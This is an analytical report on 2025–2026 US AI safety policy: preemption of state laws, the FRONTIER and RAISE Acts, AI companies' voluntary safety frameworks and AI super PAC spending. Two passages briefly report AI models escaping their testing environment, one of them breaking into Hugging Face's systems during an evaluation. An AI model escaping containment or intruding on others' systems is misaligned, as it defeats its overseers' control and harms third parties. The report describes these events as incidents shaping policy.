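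The theory is a weak argument against state safety laws in general, because a duty to report an accident or publish a safety plan does not require a model to give anyone a false answer. Colorado had also replaced its original law seven weeks before the commission voted. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind a court in any case, and this one was still a proposal in late November.

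### What became of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

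The revised law dropped the ban on release and lowered the maximum penalties to \$1 million and \$3 million. Large developers must still publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's rewrite weakened its law, but it also undercut the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A developer that already follows California's SB 53 will have to meet some shorter deadlines and deal with a second regulator, but it won't have to build its models differently. States can make their laws more uniform by copying one another, as New York did within months. Although the next state may prefer a very different law, the burden of conflicting frontier safety laws is so far mostly a prediction.

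### The offer in the FRONTIER Act

Proposals for preemption without federal duties had failed in Congress, and in 2026 some supporters of preemption began to offer federal duties in exchange for it. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan bargain even with all three branches of government involved. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of such a bargain. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

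The bipartisan draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years divided safety advocates from the start. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, said it would turn the minimum protections set by states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft gave up existing and future protections "for nothing in return".

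Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with a company's size and spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes much more than a copy of SB 53:

- **Audits.** Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year. The very largest must also retain a licensed outside body that can inspect their unredacted records at any time.
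- **Incidents.** Developers must report stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 53 does not require.
- **Penalties.** The maximum is \$1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted thirty days could cost \$30 million, compared with \$1 million under SB 53.
- **Stopping a model.** The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

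In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could keep laws that protect children, general laws such as those on fraud, and rules for businesses that use AI. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws.

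This is a better offer than tobacco campaigners usually got, at least in the duties it would impose. An advocate who cares mostly about catastrophic risk could reasonably give up SB 53 in exchange for annual audits and a power to stop a dangerous model. But the federal side of the bargain depends on future officials. The Commerce Department would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the outside inspectors, and an administration that dislikes regulation could do both badly. If federal law set a ceiling, states could not make up for this with stricter rules of their own.

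### Safety advocates who would accept preemption

Several safety groups praised the bill anyway. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, thought it meaningfully better than the June draft. Their statements show that people who had worked for state laws would consider giving some of them up. Both come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive quotations from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so they may not be representative of safety advocates in general.

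The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, set the most useful condition, that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the state duties ended on the day the president signed the bill and the federal rules arrived a year later, developers would be subject to neither for that year. Advocates who had agreed only to a federal ceiling would in effect have accepted a temporary moratorium. A clause ending state duties only when the matching federal ones begin would prevent this and barely burden a company that only wants uniformity.

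Other opponents refused any exchange. A coalition letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) in May had urged Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws, much as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights had taught health groups to do. That position is easier to defend when existing state law is strong and federal promises are vague. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly weak, so refusing every exchange could mean turning down better protection.

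### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new outline that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text. On the same day three other House members published a separate outline, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

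In the Senate, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, had worked on a different deal. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have required models to be designed with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

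In early December 2026 no federal statute overrides state AI safety laws:

| Attempt | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | Ban on enforcing state AI laws | Left out of the final bill |
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of broadband money | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
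| White House framework | Light national standard | Recommendation only |
| FTC statement | Claim that some state laws conflict with federal law | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal duties and a ceiling in three areas | Introduced in July, not passed |
| Trahan's revision | Federal duties and a floor | Outline only |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Stalled, no published text |

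Unpassed bills expire when Congress's term ends in early January, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control the House. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats controlled the House, their party's own plan would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan one as the basis for a federal law.

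### Which responses worked?

Coalitions of state officials from both parties have the best record against preemption. In a letter to Congress on 16 June 2026, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent demanded that Obernolte and Trahan's plan drop preemption. The 203 signatories were fewer than 3 per cent of all state legislators, so the near-even party split was more impressive than their number. It is harder for a Republican senator to dismiss the Republicans who run her own state than a campaign group in Washington. Preemption also takes power from state officials whatever they think about AI, so they are reliable allies against it but less reliable supporters of any particular safety rule.

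Concern about child safety helped bring the coalition together. It gave Blackburn a reason to abandon her deal with Cruz, and the administration's later proposals accommodated it. But opponents of state AI laws can answer this concern by exempting laws that protect children. The FRONTIER Act protects state laws for minors while displacing those on catastrophic risk, so legislators who care only about children have little reason to oppose its limits on other state laws. Advocates of rules for the most advanced models benefited from this alliance when Congress was considering a blanket moratorium, but would benefit much less if the moratorium were narrow.

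Strong legal arguments have protected state laws less than one might expect. EPIC has argued at each step that presidents and agencies lack the power they claim, and no court has yet tested the FTC's theory. But these arguments did not save Colorado's law, and a state that expects to win a lawsuit may still prefer to avoid several years of litigation.

Offering federal duties in exchange for uniformity produced the strongest bill, though it has not yet become law. Between June and November, the sponsors moved from blocking all state laws on AI development, to blocking them in three areas, to setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's office credited the first change to comments on the draft. Advocates who refused any deal probably helped those who were negotiating, because Trahan was under public attack in her own state and needed support from safety groups. Outside events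 may have mattered as much as advocacy. One sponsor noted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill appeared. The sponsors switched to a federal minimum two weeks after the midterm elections.

A floor gives companies much less of what they asked for. Schruers has said that preemption "for its own sake" is not the goal and that the question is whether there will be a harmonised national approach. If that is the aim, companies should be willing to accept a strict ceiling, and their response to the FRONTIER Act is a fair test of whether they are. CCIA was not among the groups whose praise Trahan's office published in July, but that does not mean it opposed the bill, and the bill left most state AI laws alone.

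Any bill in 2027 also needs Trump's signature, and he has asked for a light national standard, so a floor with strict duties may fail as the moratorium did. That outcome would hurt advocates less than the companies, because if Congress passes nothing, SB 53 remains in force, the RAISE Act takes effect in January, and Fiefia brings his bill back to Utah.

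## Do voluntary commitments build a norm or take the place of one?

Only a few American states have AI safety laws, and none settles when a developer must hold back a dangerous model. The only rules American companies have on that question are the ones they wrote themselves.

The hopeful view is that voluntary commitments build a norm. Once several companies have published safety plans, a rival without one has to explain why, and legislators can turn the practice into law knowing that firms can manage it. The sceptical view is that these commitments are policy substitution, in which a company offers a weaker or voluntary measure in place of a binding one. It is hard to tell which is happening when a commitment is first announced.

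The timing of a promise and the company's later conduct help show whether it builds a norm or takes the place of one. A promise made while a bill is gaining votes deserves more suspicion than one made when no law is in prospect. Vague wording and the absence of a penalty also suggest that the promise is a substitute, because nobody can prove a breach or punish it. The best evidence comes when keeping the promise starts to cost money. The company may then pay the cost, or ask for a law that makes its rivals pay too. If it rewrites the promise instead, it may still have been sincere when it made the original, but outsiders have learned that they can't rely on its promise.

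### A cigarette code and a car agreement

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and the FTC soon proposed requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements. That April the cigarette companies announced their own advertising code. It barred advertisements aimed at people under 21 and let an administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, fine companies up to \$100,000.

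The code helped persuade Congress to spare the companies those warnings for several years in its 1965 labelling law, although legislators from tobacco states had their own reasons to vote for it. Meyner is not known to have fined anyone, and Lorillard left the code within a few years. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until a ban passed by Congress took effect in January 1971.

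In 1998 European carmakers also headed off a law with a promise, but with a different result. They told the European Commission they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. The average in 2008 was about 154, so they delivered about 70 per cent of the promised cut. The Commission had seen the shortfall coming and proposed legislation in 2007. The resulting regulation set a target of 130 grams by 2015, with fines for missing it, and the official average fell to about 120.

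The carmakers' promise became law because it set a numerical target and a deadline, and officials checked progress every year. The cigarette companies never set a target, so nobody could measure how far short they fell.

### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack the models to find dangers, protecting model weights, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Under the text, they would last until regulation covered the same issues. Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so the companies had little legislation there to prevent. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked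 the order in January 2025.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, and the number later reached twenty. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The California Senate passed SB 1047 on the same day. The timing was a coincidence, since governments had set the summit's date long before, but opponents of the bill could now cite the new commitments.

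Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

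A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, so a company with excellent but secret security could score zero. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because the company may already have followed the practice. Wang and colleagues' most useful finding is that nobody had created a way to monitor whether companies kept their word.

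The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by November 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

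The totals are low partly because the study used a demanding standard, which a researcher at SaferAI, the organisation that produced the study, had helped to design. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies were leaving out commitments that a direct competitor had already made. But the scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better than a competitor with a higher score.

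### When the promises became expensive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the clearest promise to stop. It sorted safeguards into levels, and the third, ASL-3, was meant to prevent misuse and theft by attackers other than governments. If a model in training needed ASL-3 security before the company had it, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote allowed an exception if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, but would then press the US government to regulate.

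The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its strongest model, after building filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The next levels would have required far more, and in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy before reaching them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update to the policy so far.

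Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. Neither condition is met when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it did not promise to do so.

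The main reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's blunter remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that some of the highest security measures might be impossible without government help.

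These are serious reasons, and Anthropic stated them openly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments but argued that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". Anthropic also took on new duties, including publishing a risk report every three to six months and having outsiders review those reports for its most capable models. Still, some people had relied on the old wording. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast.

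OpenAI had loosened its own framework earlier. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall danger, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The same update moved persuasion risks, such as political manipulation, out of the framework and into OpenAI's rules for using its products. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes.

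A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's makes sense for one company but is dangerous when several have it. Suppose one developer releases a powerful model with no safeguards. A second can lower its own to just above that level, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Each stays slightly safer than the least safe developer, but that developer sets the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues warned of this kind of collective weakening in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

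In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards.

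Here the framework worked roughly as its supporters had hoped, because OpenAI applied its highest threshold to its own product and accepted a delay. But the company also began rewriting the framework just as a model reached that threshold. A useful test of the new version is whether it would have delayed Astra as long as the old one did.

### Which promises became law?

| Promise | Made at | Binding version in December 2026 |
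|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Protect model weights | White House | California requires large developers to describe their protections |
| Let outsiders test models | White House | EU code of practice, with exceptions, for companies that sign it |
| Mark AI-generated content | White House | EU AI Act |
| Stop if risks stay too high | Seoul | No American law; signatories of the EU code decide what risk is acceptable |

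AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws, which also cover incident reporting. Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks like its own with informing the laws. This is plausible, because California could hardly have required large developers to publish safety frameworks in 2025 if nobody had known what one looked like, and the companies that already had one gave up little by accepting the requirement.

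The hopeful view, that voluntary commitments build a norm, is right about disclosure but not about the promise to stop. California and New York both dropped their proposed release bans, and Anthropic then cited slow government action as a reason for weakening its own pledge. Substitution can do this kind of harm without anyone planning it, when legislators leave a subject to companies that later find they can't manage it without legislators. This criticism applies less to Anthropic, which supported SB 53, than to the companies that fought SB 1047 and also pointed to competitors' conduct.

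### Keeping the words and losing the norm

A company can also keep a promise, or obey a law, in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Evading International Norms* (2021), the political scientist Zoltán Búzás describes governments that comply technically with a law while violating the norm behind it. In August 2010 French officials ordered the police to clear illegal camps, "as a priority those of the Roma". After an outcry over discrimination, the government issued a new order that did not mention Roma, and the expulsions continued. Such evasion is possible because a law never covers everything the norm does.

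Carmakers found such a gap too. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that emissions on the road exceeded the laboratory figures by about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015. Carmakers had learned to optimise their cars for the official test. As a result, much of the improvement after the binding target appeared only in laboratory tests.

The simplest way for an AI company to evade a promise is to redefine its terms. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with access to model weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company published the change and argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be correct, but a company that could not meet its own standard would have made the same change.

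A commitment's scope can also be narrow from the start. The first White House commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a new model that only matched the leading ones. The September 2023 version improved on this by comparing each model with the same company's previous best.

Enforcement itself has created the newest gap, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less in it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There are innocent reasons to separate them, since the laws define risks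 in their own ways and lawyers like precision. But if the attorney general can enforce only the legal document, the most ambitious promises stay voluntary, and it is not yet clear how a court would treat them.

### How to make a promise harder to drop

Public scoring takes fewer resources than the other remedies. It lets customers and future employees compare companies, and a good score for one company undermines another's claim that a practice is impossible. But companies can raise their scores just by writing better documents. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that it was met, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

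Outside audits can check conduct as well as documents. Anthropic's reviewers are to see nearly complete risk reports and may publish their disagreements, but as of February 2026 the company's models did not yet require such a review, and the company was only running pilots. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger incentive. Private bodies licensed by government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that competing certifiers could adapt faster than a single regulator.

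Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 shopped around for favourable credit ratings. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government willing to withdraw a lax certifier's licence. His scheme also takes away victims' ability to sue, so the audits would need to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.

Employees are often the first to learn that a company has broken a commitment. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on more general laws. Fewer employees may also be able to notice problems at Anthropic, which in July 2026 stopped promising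 to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises to show them to at least 200. The company said it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

Since the late 1990s, the FTC has enforced companies' own privacy promises by treating broken ones as deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay \$5 billion for violating an earlier settlement with the commission. Companies responded to this enforcement partly by writing vaguer privacy policies. SB 53 guards against vagueness by listing subjects that every framework must address, but developers still choose their own thresholds. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving government the power to verify what they claim. The approach requires officials who can tell weak thresholds from strong ones.

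California is not publicly known to have penalised anyone under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody knew what would count as a violation. Until a court or the attorney general decides, developers can interpret their own unclear commitments as they choose.

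The Hugging Face breach exposed a larger gap, because SB 53 did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By October OpenAI was urging governments to test models before release and to support independent assessments. Stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request serves its interests as well as the public's. The request gives legislators an unusually good chance to pass rules that a leading developer has said it would accept.

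## What do campaign money, lawsuits and official retaliation achieve?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave \$25 million to a campaign network that wants Congress to override state laws like California's SB 53. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen that bill. The Brockmans gave the money personally, and a company's president may disagree with its policy staff. But a legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill has to consider the money as well as the company's request.

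### Why a threat can work when nobody carries it out

Opponents of a rule can weaken support for it without persuading anyone that it is bad, by making legislators, critics or suppliers expect to suffer for supporting it. If the threat alone makes these people hold back, the opponents have used almost no money or effort, and journalists have no event to report.

A campaign fund can frighten far more people than it could afford to attack. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the Brockmans' network, Leading the Future, had \$34 million in hand in late October 2026. The network had already spent about \$8.2 million against one candidate, so it could have paid for four more campaigns of that size. Congress has 535 members, but few of them write AI bills. If ten did, four attacks would give each a 40 per cent chance of becoming a target. With a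 hundred sponsors the chance would fall to 4 per cent, so the first few sponsors take most of the risk.

### Lobbying and threats to leave

Companies lobby far more often than they attack anyone. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent \$1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from \$260,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about \$3 million in 2025. Meta spent about \$24 million in 2024 on all subjects, not only AI. These totals leave out state lobbying. But Leading the Future spent more attacking one candidate than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Lobbying also gives officials information they need, and a campaign network funded by a company's investors can influence a meeting even if the company's lobbyist doesn't mention it.

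Companies sometimes threaten to leave a jurisdiction instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI warned in its letter on SB 1047 that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Moving their offices would not have helped companies much, because the bill also covered developers elsewhere that did business in the state.

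A threat to leave is more credible when the company would lose little by leaving. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its service in Australia to resist a law that could make it pay publishers. The government amended it within days. After Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news there in August 2023 and kept it blocked, but the law stayed in force. Meta could do this because news brought it little revenue. An AI developer that stopped selling its main product in Europe would lose one of its largest markets.

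### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later to counter it. Public First's leaders are the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat who had criticised the first draft of the federal preemption bill, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Both networks have separate Democratic and Republican arms.

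Most of the figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages in the writer Molly White's database of campaign filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light federal law that overrides stricter state rules | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, \$25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, \$25 million together | Anthropic, \$40 million to the parent non-profit; Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, \$1 million |
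| Raised by its super PACs | \$80.8 million | \$12.9 million |
| Spent on congressional races | \$37.6 million in 50 races | \$23.3 million in 14 races, by 22 October |

Anthropic's gifts went to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, and Anthropic (2026) states that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This condition matters less than it seems, because paying for public education frees other donors' money for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action passed nearly \$10 million to one of the network's super PACs in one reporting period. Public First Action does not have to name the donors of that money.

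Leading the Future has its own secretive non-profit, Build American AI. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than \$140 million. Its super PACs have reported raising far less.

White's database puts total spending by AI super PACs at \$79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker, run by the news site Transformer, which counted \$72.3 million by 6 November, including \$27.9 million spent by the industry's side. The industry's \$27.9 million is almost \$10 million less than White attributes to Leading the Future alone, so claims about which side spent more deserve little trust. Neither total includes state elections, for which Meta has its own groups. Meta gave one of these groups \$45 million to fight state AI bills, according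 to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

The \$250 million in campaign spending reported in some headlines includes money from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about \$170 million of it to crypto. The most expensive defeat of the year was in the Ohio Senate race, where the crypto industry spent \$64 million, and it is not evidence of what AI money achieves.

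### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent \$8.2 million against him, nearly all the money it spent opposing anyone. One early advertisement said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Others attacked his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. Bores said the aim was to make people afraid.

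Public First spent \$13.2 million supporting Bores, more than half of what it spent on all candidates. Together with other groups that favour regulation, it spent about \$19 million on his side, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety and won with 39 per cent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

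Leading the Future therefore removed a candidate, but his policy position survived. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signals that it will target anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry, while Public First signals that it will help them. If politicians believe Public First, Leading the Future's threat is weaker, because anyone attacked for sponsoring a bill can also expect to be defended.

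Nobody can count the legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill. There was no obvious general retreat from AI legislation, since Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. But that bill would have overridden Bores's RAISE Act and similar laws, as Leading the Future wanted, so its introduction is also consistent with some legislators having been deterred.

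### The November results

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries, but a network can easily build such a record by giving money to favourites. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. All of Public First's candidates except Bores had also won. White found that Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races.

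The two AI networks avoided most close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table lists seven competitive seats where the networks spent money in the primary, the general election or both. It combines Sataua's figures with those from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

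| Seat | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | \$4.8 million for Graham (R) | | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1 | \$590,000 for Flint (R) | | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1 | \$509,000 for Buckhout (R) | | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25 | \$260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | \$857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2 | | \$960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
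| Colorado 8 | | \$600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | \$274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races and Public First in two of its four. Of the \$6.2 million that Leading the Future spent on these seats, about \$5.9 million supported losing candidates, most of it in South Carolina.

### Did AI money decide any race?

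Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but this claim ignored its own losses in Florida and Alabama. Leading the Future had drawn the opposite lesson from the primaries. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that the group's "recent success" had let it support more candidates who want a national framework. By October, Altman thought AI money in politics was clearly not working.

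The results do not show that any of them is right. Democrats had a good year and won all six races in the table in which they had a candidate, so somebody who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted those six results. Groups also choose their races, so a high success rate may only mean that they chose safe ones. The same doubt applies to the losses of all eleven candidates opposed by two groups that Gage calls "AI populist".

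The Bores race is also hard to interpret. Outside groups spent more than \$40 million on it, so at least \$13 million came from groups not involved in the AI fight. Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Early in the campaign, both AI networks gave polls to Transformer. Its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each side's poll showed its own advertisements working.

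Field experiments are better evidence because they compare voters who received a campaign's messages with similar voters who did not. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in some primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. If the same is true of campaign spending on AI, the networks were right to spend most of their money in primaries. But few legislators will read the experiments, and one who has seen \$8.2 million spent against a colleague may be cautious anyway.

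### The votes on data centres

On midterm election day, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent millions supporting Darline Graham. The spending gave her opponent, Annie Andrews, a campaign issue, and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline".

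These voters could become allies of AI safety advocates, but they want something different. A county that refuses a data centre does not make anyone test a model, and the developer may build elsewhere. A company could also satisfy many of the objectors by paying for its own power supply. The alliance would be especially awkward for Public First, because Anthropic needs data centres as much as its rivals do. The 41 votes are also a poor guide to national opinion, since people tend to call a vote where opposition is already strong. The NBC exit poll that Gage cites is broader, and 56 per cent of voters in it named AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, which advocates would need to separate.

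### Are advocates who spend the same way any better?

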